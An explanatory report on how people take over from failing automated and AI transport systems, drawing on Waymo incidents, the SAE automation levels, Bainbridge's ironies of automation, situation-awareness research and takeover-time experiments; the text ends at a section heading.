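# Human takeover when AI fails in transport: the information and skills workers need to keep a service running safely

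## What a takeover is, and who performs it

Transport companies use automation, increasingly built on AI, to drive cars, fly aircraft, run trains and sequence traffic. No such system can handle every situation, and when one fails, a person usually has to step in. A takeover occurs when a person assumes a task, or one decision within a task, that an automated system was performing. That person may be at the controls, at a desk in another country or in a tow truck. Continuity of service means that the transport keeps running after part of it has failed, possibly at reduced capacity. Continuity depends a good deal on what the person taking over knows at the time and has practised beforehand.

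One such takeover happened in Austin, Texas, early on 1 March 2026. A Waymo robotaxi attempting a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting stopped sideways in the road, with an ambulance behind it. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the recording, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. He could get in about 30 seconds later, and then took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance found another route, and the police say the delay had no serious consequences.

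The officer already knew how to drive, but to move this car he also needed to know that the code would connect him to someone, how to get in, and how to switch off the driving system. He was following a protocol from Waymo's training guide for emergency responders.

Unlike many people who take over, he could also see the street. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) assume that a driver needs all three before choosing an action. Someone who has only been watching a task, or has been absent from it, may be out of the loop, meaning that they have lost track of what is happening. This is partly because watching gives a person so little to do.

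### How the automation fails

Before some failures, the system detects that it is near its limit and issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must act. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an American industry guide, gives the example of a car that drives itself in slow, dense motorway traffic and alerts the driver when the traffic clears, when the motorway is about to end or when a snowstorm sets in. The driver then knows that it is time to take over, and perhaps why, but still has to find out where the other cars are and what to do about them.

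Other systems stop without warning. An unlatched door, a jammed seatbelt or a flat battery can each immobilise a Waymo car, according to Jacobs in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. The car in Austin stopped because its software had two things to reconcile at once. To a worker on the pavement, these stops look much the same, even though some can be fixed by pushing a door shut and others need a tow truck.

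In a silent failure, the system keeps running but makes an error and gives no warning. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens in a car. The system either misses a hazard or plans a path that runs into one. In both cases it does not request a takeover because it has not detected a problem, so the worker has to notice the failure without being alerted. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car approached a line of traffic that the California Highway Patrol was holding back while crews cleared debris from a freeway, and began edging towards a gap. Officers noticed because they were at the scene. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* that they blocked the car with their cruisers and had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

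The last kind starts outside the vehicle, in a system that many vehicles share, such as electric power, a mobile network or a positioning signal. One event makes many vehicles need help at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) mentions one case, the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, in which robotaxis froze because traffic lights were out. The worker has to find out how far the trouble extends and decide whom to help first, perhaps using a telephone line or a screen that depends on the same failed system.

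### Who has to act

The usual starting point for road vehicles is a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the role that designers expect the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle to play. Only two columns of the scale's table matter for takeovers.

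| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act when the automation reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, while engaged | A person ready to resume driving |
| 4 | The system, within set areas or conditions | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

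At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for itself, but the person is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions* offers the rule of thumb that anyone the designers expect to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond in good time to a takeover request. The role table in Simmons Wavelength's law-firm guide, *Level of Driving Automation*, adds that the same person must also respond to failures in the vehicle itself, such as a burst tyre.

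At Level 4, nobody has to take over to make the car safe. The scale describes who drives and who handles a failure, but it doesn't specify who gets a stranded car out of the road. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, but the table has no role for the policeman who moved the car in Austin.

**The person on board** is the driver, pilot, train driver or ship's officer. This worker can feel the vehicle move and look out of the window, and usually has the least time to take over.

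**The remote assistant** gives an automated vehicle advice or answers from a distance while the vehicle keeps control. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants respond to requests and do not monitor the cars continuously, and the driving system may reject their suggestions. About 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. An assistant therefore starts each case without having followed the events that led to it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from the role.

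A remote worker who is only asked for advice can in practice end up controlling what a vehicle does. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The assistant never touched a steering control, but had taken over the key decision about whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause, so it is unclear whether the wrong answer came from the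 picture on the screen, the wording of the question, haste or a simple slip, each of which would need a different remedy. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator has since opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

**The remote driver** controls the vehicle's movement directly from a distance. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, includes real-time braking and steering, with authority to overrule the automation. BSI also counts anyone who watches the road from beyond line of sight in order to intervene immediately. That seems right for a takeover, because a person ready to brake needs a live, complete picture as much as one who is already steering. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that a company should choose between the two by listing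 the situations in its operating area that the vehicle cannot handle alone. If a question and an answer would resolve all of them, the company does not need a remote driver.

**The control-room operator**, such as an air traffic controller, rail dispatcher or bus fleet supervisor, looks after the traffic as a whole. This worker needs to know which vehicles have a problem, which routes are free and who has already heard about the problem. Waymo rejects the comparison of its assistants with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows each flight for the whole journey. French rules also distinguish the operator who carries out a remote intervention from the supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry.

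**The field crew** goes to the vehicle. For Waymo, this includes contractors who shut doors for $20 or more and tow cars back to base. Jacobs relays a Los Angeles towing company's remark to The Washington Post that finding the car can take ten minutes to an hour. Police and firefighters also do this work, though they never signed up for it. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes San Francisco's emergency management director, who complained that they were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency responders had asked for the ability to move the cars, and that it did not want this to become the default.

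### Stopping, carrying on and going back

A takeover, or an automatic fallback in its place, can leave a service in different states. The vehicle may have stopped safely, the automation may be back in control, or the service may be running in degraded mode, a planned way of operating with less automation, usually slower or with less traffic. Because "recovered" can refer to any of these states, it is easy to overlook which one occurred.

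A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes safety practices, describes it as the designed response to circumstances beyond the system's abilities, after which the vehicle can request remote assistance. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. Stopping lowers the risk that the vehicle will hit something, but it also ends the trip. If no one can restart or remove the vehicle, it may end service for everyone behind it on that road or track. In Austin the halted car was a hazard because an ambulance needed the lane. A train that stops in a tunnel leaves its passengers to wait there or walk out along the track, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

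Running a service in degraded mode keeps people moving but requires more of the staff. A metro that loses its automatic train operation might run trains by hand, at low speed and with longer gaps, if enough people on shift can still drive a train and know the rules for driving by hand. A company can also reduce the service and leave the automation unchanged. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide in November 2026, after California banned its cars from the state's freeways, and continued to operate mainly on local roads.

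A return to automatic operation deserves the most suspicion of any result, even though it seems the best. Someone has to establish that the cause of the problem has gone and that the system is now interpreting its surroundings correctly. In the school bus case, the failure was the car's prompt return to automatic operation.

### The time condition

The time budget runs from the first sign that a person is needed to the moment when action comes too late. A takeover can succeed only if

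**time budget ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + any link delay.**

The kind of failure affects how the time available for a takeover is spent. A takeover request shortens the time needed to notice the problem. A silent failure can use up all the available time before anyone notices it, and after an unexplained stop the main task is to understand what happened. Link delay, the time that pictures and commands spend travelling over a network, affects only remote staff. Waymo gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, sending a picture abroad and getting a reply takes about half a second. That hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for a yes or no, but a car driven remotely at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres in that time.

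Experimenters usually measure a shorter time than the full sum. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, typically a small turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. That input can be wrong, and even when it is right, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. The reviewers subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended, which left an average of 6 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so most of the recommended budget comes after the first input.

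Averages can also mislead by hiding the slowest takeovers. Suppose that a system gives its operators 10 seconds, and that in trials the full sequence, from noticing to completed action, takes a median of 6 seconds, with a 95th percentile of 14 seconds. The typical operator finishes with 4 seconds to spare, but more than one takeover in twenty fails, because 5 per cent need more than 14 seconds and others need between 10 and 14.

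The share of takeovers that exceed the 10-second limit depends on the shape of the distribution. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the invented times follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for such data, about 16 per cent exceed 10 seconds. If the trials did not include link delay, adding half a second for it would raise that share to about 19 per cent. For 99 in 100 takeovers to finish in time, the designers would need to allow about 20 seconds or make the slow cases faster.

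The person must act in time, but acting in time does not make the action correct. The assistant in Michigan answered while the car was still waiting, and the answer was wrong.

### Evidence from older automation

Much of what researchers know about takeovers comes from conventional automation, such as autopilots and older driver-assistance systems, whose designers wrote the rules by hand. Whether a finding also applies to AI depends on its subject. Findings on human attention, practice and reaction should carry over where the worker is in the same position, watching or elsewhere while the machine does the task, with little time to act. A person's reaction time does not depend on whether the software learned its behaviour or an engineer wrote it.

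Remarks at a workshop on AI risk suggest the same, though they are more opinion and second-hand report than evidence. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which, as an organisation automated more tasks, fewer people had the experience to judge when and how to intervene. David Bates of Harvard feared that people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate.

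Findings that depend on how the machine fails apply less well to learned systems. A pilot can learn the listed failure modes of a conventional autopilot and rehearse a procedure for each. A learned system may fail in a situation nobody listed, even with every component working, and an update can change where it is likely to fail. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on displays that explain a car's decisions to its driver assumed the car had perceived the road correctly. When it has not, a clear explanation of the planned manoeuvre may only make a wrong plan easier to believe. Results from automation that reports its own faults need to be retested before anyone relies on them for automation that may not.

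## Why supervising a system is poor preparation for taking over

A worker who supervises an automated system spends most of the time watching it do the job correctly. The standard argument that this is poor preparation for taking over comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial process plants, with a little about aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people would expect. In this case, people would expect a worker who supervises the system to be able to do the job when the system can't.

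### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them, so he automates every task he knows how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person, and they tend to include the abnormal cases.

Automation also takes away the practice workers need for those cases. An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The expert's sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent long enough watching may have become a beginner. He then has to wait for the effect of each adjustment, and if it looks wrong, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own mistake. The plant probably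 does have a fault, since otherwise he would not be taking over, so he needs more skill than usual at a time when he has less. A train driver who brakes by hand only a few times a year, when the automatic system can't cope with wet rails, is in much the same position.

Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall more easily what they use often. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can make up for this, since students understand and remember little of it without practical exercises. She reports a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which their successors would never acquire. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, evidently because they wanted to stay in practice.

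Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a picture of the current shift, including what has just happened, what they expect next and what they have already decided. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build this picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, so they act on very little information.

People are bad at the monitoring that should keep that picture up to date. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nobody can check the computer's decisions as it makes them either, because the company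 installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do. This is a problem for any company that expects to save on training. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in and so get no practice in their ordinary work.

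### Three levels of awareness

Bainbridge's description of the shift is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A person out of the loop can lose any of them.

Perception lapses when supervisors' attention drifts, or when the automation removes a cue they used to get from doing the work, such as the feel of the controls. Comprehension suffers because supervisors take information in passively, and may have every fact on the screen without having worked out how the facts fit together. Projecting what will happen next requires a mental model, an idea of how the vehicle and its automation behave, and supervisors who rarely see the unusual modes have a poor one.

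Endsley describes how an experienced crew lost track of their situation before the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilots of a Boeing 757 entered "R" into the flight computer for a nearby beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, that letter stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened and turned back towards their course, still descending. They knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they knew how close the ground was. The crew received no takeover request, and Endsley asks when pilots in that position should stop trying to make the automation work and fly by hand.

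Her later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), generalises the problem as an "automation conundrum". The more automated and reliable a system is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to take over successfully. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* supports part of this by linking low awareness to slower decisions after an expert system failed.

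### Trust, surprise and modes

People also tend to stop checking automation that is reliable. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of research on complacency, quotes an aviation definition based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to say when the assumption becomes unjustified, because a controller who has seen a tool work ten thousand times has good reason to expect it to work again. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, distinguishes general confidence in a system from confidence in it at a given moment. Confidence at a given moment depends on whether the system is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions its designers planned for, and whether its actions will serve the operator's goals. A supervisor must stay aware of the system to judge these things, which becomes harder during a long, uneventful watch.

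Automation can surprise even a supervisor who is watching it closely. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives the example of an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994. As the aircraft approached its target altitude, the software fixed a schedule of climb rates based on the conditions at that moment. During a simulated engine failure, it carried on as though both engines were giving full power. The nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft lost speed and went out of control.

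Mode confusion is a more ordinary form of surprise. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with an instruction, so the same number can mean different things in different modes. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot who makes this error knows that the automation is on but is wrong about what it is doing. Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) calls for automation that clearly shows its state and any change of state, and for training in its logic.

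### What partners have to share

The problems described so far concern one person's thinking. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, examine how people coordinate when they work together, which they call joint activity. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The agreement includes a duty to give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights so that other drivers know to expect odd behaviour.

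An autopilot can disengage with much less notice. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the autopilot compensates, and the crew may notice nothing. Once it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over too late or be unprepared for the disturbance. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants, where a controller that corrects for a fault also hides it. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Alarms with fixed thresholds are only a partial remedy. Klein and colleagues find that they usually go off too late, or too early and therefore too often.

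Putting information on a screen doesn't ensure that the worker has seen it, so a handover also needs some way to check. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check.

Klein and colleagues say that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into an agreement to work as a team, and the best they imagine is a partner like a young child or a novice. But a designer can still apply the requirements of teamwork without taking the metaphor literally. The "intentions" of a sequencing tool, for example, can simply be the instructions it will send next unless someone stops it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the requirements to letting people see what the automation is doing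 and will do next, and letting them redirect it easily.

### What a handover must convey

The list in the table below combines these theories and does not appear in this form in any of the works. The control-room case beside it is invented. In it, an AI system sequences eleven aircraft arriving at a busy airport and sends them speed instructions by data link, while one controller supervises. The system then stops, and the alarm reads only "Sequencing unavailable".

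| What to convey | Why the person needs it | In the arrivals case |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Perception may have lapsed | Flight 31 is 5 nautical miles behind Flight 12 and 60 knots faster |
| Recent actions | Earlier instructions are still taking effect | Flight 12 has slowed as instructed; Flight 31 has not acknowledged the same instruction |
| Current plan | The traffic is already partway through it | Flight 12 lands first, then Flight 31, both passing south of a storm |
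| Reason for stopping | It shows what else may be affected and whether the automation can resume | Two surveillance sources disagree about Flight 40 |
| Doubtful data | The person might otherwise rely on it | Flight 40 may be up to 3 miles from its displayed position |
| Constraints | Some actions that look possible are not | The storm has closed the northern route; Flight 52 is short of fuel |
| Time left | It determines what to do first | Two minutes until Flights 31 and 12 are too close |
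| Who holds authority | Two parties may act at once, or neither | The controller now has all eleven; the system will send nothing until the controller restarts it |

Flight 31 is 60 knots faster, so it gains one nautical mile a minute. If the required separation is 3 miles, it has 2 miles to spare and will use them up in two minutes.

A controller who gets only the alarm can see eleven symbols and their speeds but has to reconstruct the plan. Seeing Flight 12 slow down, the controller might reasonably assume that the system had also slowed the aircraft behind it. If it takes 90 seconds to discover that it hadn't, only 30 seconds remain to choose an instruction, speak it and have the pilot respond. Reading all eight items would also use up the time. The first message should therefore give the pair of aircraft at risk, the missing acknowledgement, the two minutes remaining and the change of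 authority, and leave the storm and the fuel for the next minute. The radar display itself should show that Flight 40's position is doubtful, because the controller might otherwise trust it.

In a silent failure no message comes, so the order of the items won't help. The controller then depends on what was already on display, which is a reason to show the state, recent actions and plan continuously.

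It is easy to leave out who has authority because it seems obvious. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs, in the second it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in the third it acts and notifies the controller, who can veto the action. The interface shows who owns each task, because when the assistant changes modes, a controller could easily be waiting for it to act while it waits for the controller's approval. The assistant is restricted to non-critical tasks and the controller keeps aircraft separated, which rules out the arrangement in the invented case.

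### What learned systems add

Bainbridge's operator could not check a computer's decisions in real time, but the computer followed written rules, so an engineer could trace a bad decision afterwards. With a learned system, tracing a decision may be difficult even then. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary for high-consequence industries, warns that AI cannot handle many situations outside its training, that the limits of the training data are often hidden, and that users have trouble understanding what the system is doing and why. A supervisor who cannot tell which situations fall outside the system's training doesn't know when to watch more closely. In the arrivals case, the tool might handle ordinary storms well but misjudge an unusual mix of aircraft types, with nothing on the screen to distinguish the two.

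Updates can also make a controller's knowledge of the tool out of date. Suppose the controller has learned over a year that the tool leaves too little room behind heavy aircraft. An update may correct this fault and introduce another, leaving the controller watching for the wrong one. The year's record of good performance becomes a less reliable guide, because it comes partly from the old version. Veyrié and colleagues name changing performance as one reason it is hard to keep the expectations of people and learned systems aligned. Systems that adapt to individual users may make this worse. Klein and colleagues warned in 2004 that more adaptable automation might also be less predictable.

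Procedures cover only the failures that someone anticipated. Bainbridge noted the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She recommended teaching operators general strategies for unfamiliar faults. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) draws a further lesson from her paper: variation in how people work is an asset that procedures and automation depend on, although human-factors practice tends to treat it as a liability. This variation seems especially valuable when a failure is one the designers did not foresee.

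### Does reliability make up for it?

Someone could accept all of this and still think it matters little. If automation prevents a thousand crashes and failed takeovers cause ten, people are better off with the automation. The harm from failed takeovers is

**takeovers per mile × share that fail × harm per failure.**

Endsley's conundrum concerns only the share of takeovers that fail, not the total number of failures. If a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles and 2 per cent of takeovers fail, there would be 20 failures per million miles. If a better system needs a takeover every 10,000 miles, but its drivers pay less attention and fail 10 per cent of the time, there would be 10. The total would halve even though drivers were five times as likely to fail at each takeover.

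This is a good objection, and the conundrum alone does not refute it. Whether the objection holds depends on how often people are exposed to a failure, how severe the failure is, and whether the vehicle can stop safely.

Figures in Endsley's 2018 talk show that takeovers must be far more reliable to match human drivers on fatal crashes than on crashes overall. American drivers had one crash per 491,641 miles in 2015 and one fatal crash per 95 million. Waymo's test cars in 2017 had one disengagement, a switch from automated to manual driving, per 5,596 miles. If every disengagement had required a takeover, and nothing else could cause a crash, the cars would have matched human drivers' overall crash rate as long as no more than about one takeover in 88 ended in a crash. To match the fatal crash rate, no more than about one in 17,000 could have ended in a fatal crash. These figures are no guide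 to Waymo's cars today, and many disengagements were probably harmless, but a takeover record that looks excellent for minor crashes may be almost no evidence of how well takeovers prevent fatal ones.

Automation can make its own failures more dangerous. The National Research Council expected that automating air traffic control could allow aircraft to fly closer together, leaving less time to recover from a failure. Controllers with weaker skills and less awareness would also need more time to recover. Both changes can reduce the safety margin, which is the difference between the time available and the time needed.

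A safe stop removes much of the difficulty, as Bainbridge recognised. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it automatically, so nobody has to recover a lost skill in seconds. Where it isn't, as in an aircraft, a person can manage if the process will stay stable for several minutes. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response at whatever cost. If none was possible and failure would be unacceptable, she argued that the plant should not be built. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to vehicles that cannot stop. It also applies to a metro train halted in a tunnel, but staff there have longer to think.

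The theory also goes too far if it implies that automation always leaves people less prepared. The National Research Council notes that a tool that projects flight paths may make a conflict easier to understand, and that a lighter workload can free a controller to keep track of the traffic. Bainbridge herself cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, apparently because the autopilot had freed them to think. How people use the freed time seems to matter more than how much of the task is automated.

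### What theory cannot supply

These accounts predict that an out-of-practice controller will be slower, but none of them gives a duration or an error rate. The National Research Council calls its own curve of recovery time against automation "plausible, but hypothetical", and adds that nobody knew well how much controllers' skills decline with disuse.

Calculating the missing numbers from a model of the system is risky, because a result such as 0.997 reliability can look exact but omit factors that affect reliability. Human error rates vary with fatigue, stress and expertise. Two people at one console are not independent safeguards, because a trainee may hesitate to challenge a senior colleague. Some failures are not in the model, such as one mentioned by the National Research Council, in which a construction worker with a digger cut the power to New York's approach control centre.

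Analysts can, however, rerun a model with a range of assumed values to find where human performance changes the outcome. For the arrivals case, they could vary the controller's recovery time from 30 seconds to three minutes and find that the outcome changes at two minutes. They would still need to time real controllers to learn whether recovery takes more or less than that.

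## Experiments on regaining control

Researchers measure how quickly people regain control by having them supervise an automated task, usually in a simulator, and then making the automation fail or hand the task back. They time the response and score what the person does next. Some also test what the person knew about the situation, which helps show whether a slow or poor response came from lost awareness.

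### More automation, harder recovery

*Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* used a navigation task and linked poor awareness to slower decisions after an expert system failed. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The most likely cause of the loss was that people had stopped working things out and were passively taking in what the system gave them.

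Eighteen experiments that compared different degrees of automation, in fields from process control to aviation, had mostly similar results, which suggests that the finding is not peculiar to one navigation task. A system that interprets information counts as less automated than one that also recommends an action, and a system that carries out the action counts as more automated still. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, summarises the results. It is 1 if every step up in automation improved performance and −1 if every step made it worse.

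More automation generally helped performance while the automation worked (average tau = 0.51). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29). Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because any statistically significant difference counted as a step in the ranking, however small. A tau of −0.34 could go with a delay of half a second or half a minute. Six of the 11 experiments that measured awareness were exceptions to the pattern. In four, the degree of automation made no difference to awareness, and in the other two, people were more aware with more automation.

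The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared a system that helps people understand a situation with one that helps them choose what to do. In this comparison, the tau for routine work rose to 0.68 and the tau for recovery fell to −0.90. In air traffic control, the first kind of system might highlight two converging aircraft, while the second would also pick which one should turn. A controller who loses the second system has had no recent practice in making that choice. The −0.90 comes from six experiments at most, so it is more useful as a rough guide to where to look than as a precise estimate.

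One experiment suggests that choosing the actions yourself may not be enough. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 university students eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students had to plan. In ten-minute trials, the experimenters tested ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials, the students had to return to manual control three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In others, the screen froze and the experimenters asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

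The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the targets and the computer eliminated them. But according to Endsley's talk, people recovered most slowly from an automation failure if the system had let them queue tasks in advance. At this level, called batch processing, students still chose every target, but they did so earlier, and their attention may have been on a later part of the queue when the automation failed. A rail dispatcher who sets up the next half-hour of train movements and lets the system run them is in a similar position.

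Recovery also did not simply get worse from one level of automation to the next. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)* contributed a tau of only 0.03 for recovery to the pooled results, and situation awareness tended to be better at the more automated levels. "More automation" is therefore a crude description, because two systems that do the same amount of the work can leave a person with quite different things to think about.

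Pilots show a milder form of the effect. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified a target, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made that decision themselves. The monitoring task measures alertness during normal operation, so the result supports the argument about recovery only indirectly.

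Catching coloured boxes is very different from running a control room. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such tasks can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They would rather study complex work itself and draw design principles from that. Their doubt is hard to dismiss, since students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. The trade-off looked no different in the three experiments that used experts in realistic simulations, but three experiments could easily miss a difference.

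### How soon drivers respond

Car drivers have taken part in far more takeover experiments than any other group discussed here. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Their mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, according to the review by Liang and colleagues, but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The range is so wide that the average is of little use unless the reader also knows what the drivers were doing and what was in front of them.

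Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of faster or slower responses in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, compared studies with one another, and combined both comparisons in a statistical model. All three methods identified the same factors. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They responded later if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

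The effects of devices and visual tasks are easy to understand, because a driver must put the phone down and look up before doing anything else. The effect of urgency is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A driver who has 20 seconds may finish reading a sentence first, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver was in no hurry. A very short one may mean that the driver was frightened.

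Having a conversation affects takeover time less than doing a task that occupies the eyes or hands. The table gives mean takeover times in seconds from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, as reported in the review by Liang and colleagues. Every takeover request was a sound, and every situation was urgent.

| Vehicles per km per lane | Younger, no call | Younger, on a call | Older, no call | Older, on a call |
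|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| 20 or more | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to dense traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds in every column. The phone call added less than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly quicker during a call than without one. Drivers in dense traffic probably need the extra second to find a gap.

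The hazard can also matter more than the distraction. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator take over when they met a pedestrian or a crash on the road ahead. Before that, the drivers had been doing nothing else, holding a conversation or working on a memory task. Takeovers were slower and more varied for the pedestrian than for the crash. The extra tasks affected how people handled the car less than the type of hazard did. A driver has to guess what a pedestrian will do next, whereas a crashed car stays where it is.

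Pooled results from 51 other road studies contradict two of these findings. In those studies, takeover times were 10.8 per cent shorter with each step up in traffic and 36.7 per cent longer when the request was urgent. But the studies also differed in other ways, such as the road, the warning and the people taking part. The experiment by Körber and colleagues varied the traffic and kept everything else the same, so it deserves more weight on the effect of traffic.

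The two sets of results on urgency may measure different things, since a situation can be urgent or a warning can merely sound urgent. The road also makes a difference. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted quickly to urgent signals on straight roads. On bends, where a driver can't safely grab the wheel and turn it, they reacted more slowly to urgent signals than to calmer ones.

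Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and its spread rise together, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. The older drivers in dense traffic who were not on a call averaged 3.41 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.39. If their times follow a lognormal curve, one driver in 20 would take more than 6 seconds to make a first input, and one in 100 would take nearly 8 seconds or more.

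Drivers seem to be quicker in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably watching for trouble, while many simulator participants are typing or watching a video when the request comes. If so, the difference is due more to what people were doing than to the simulators, and it would be a mistake to use the real-car average to plan for distracted drivers.

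### From the first input to stable control

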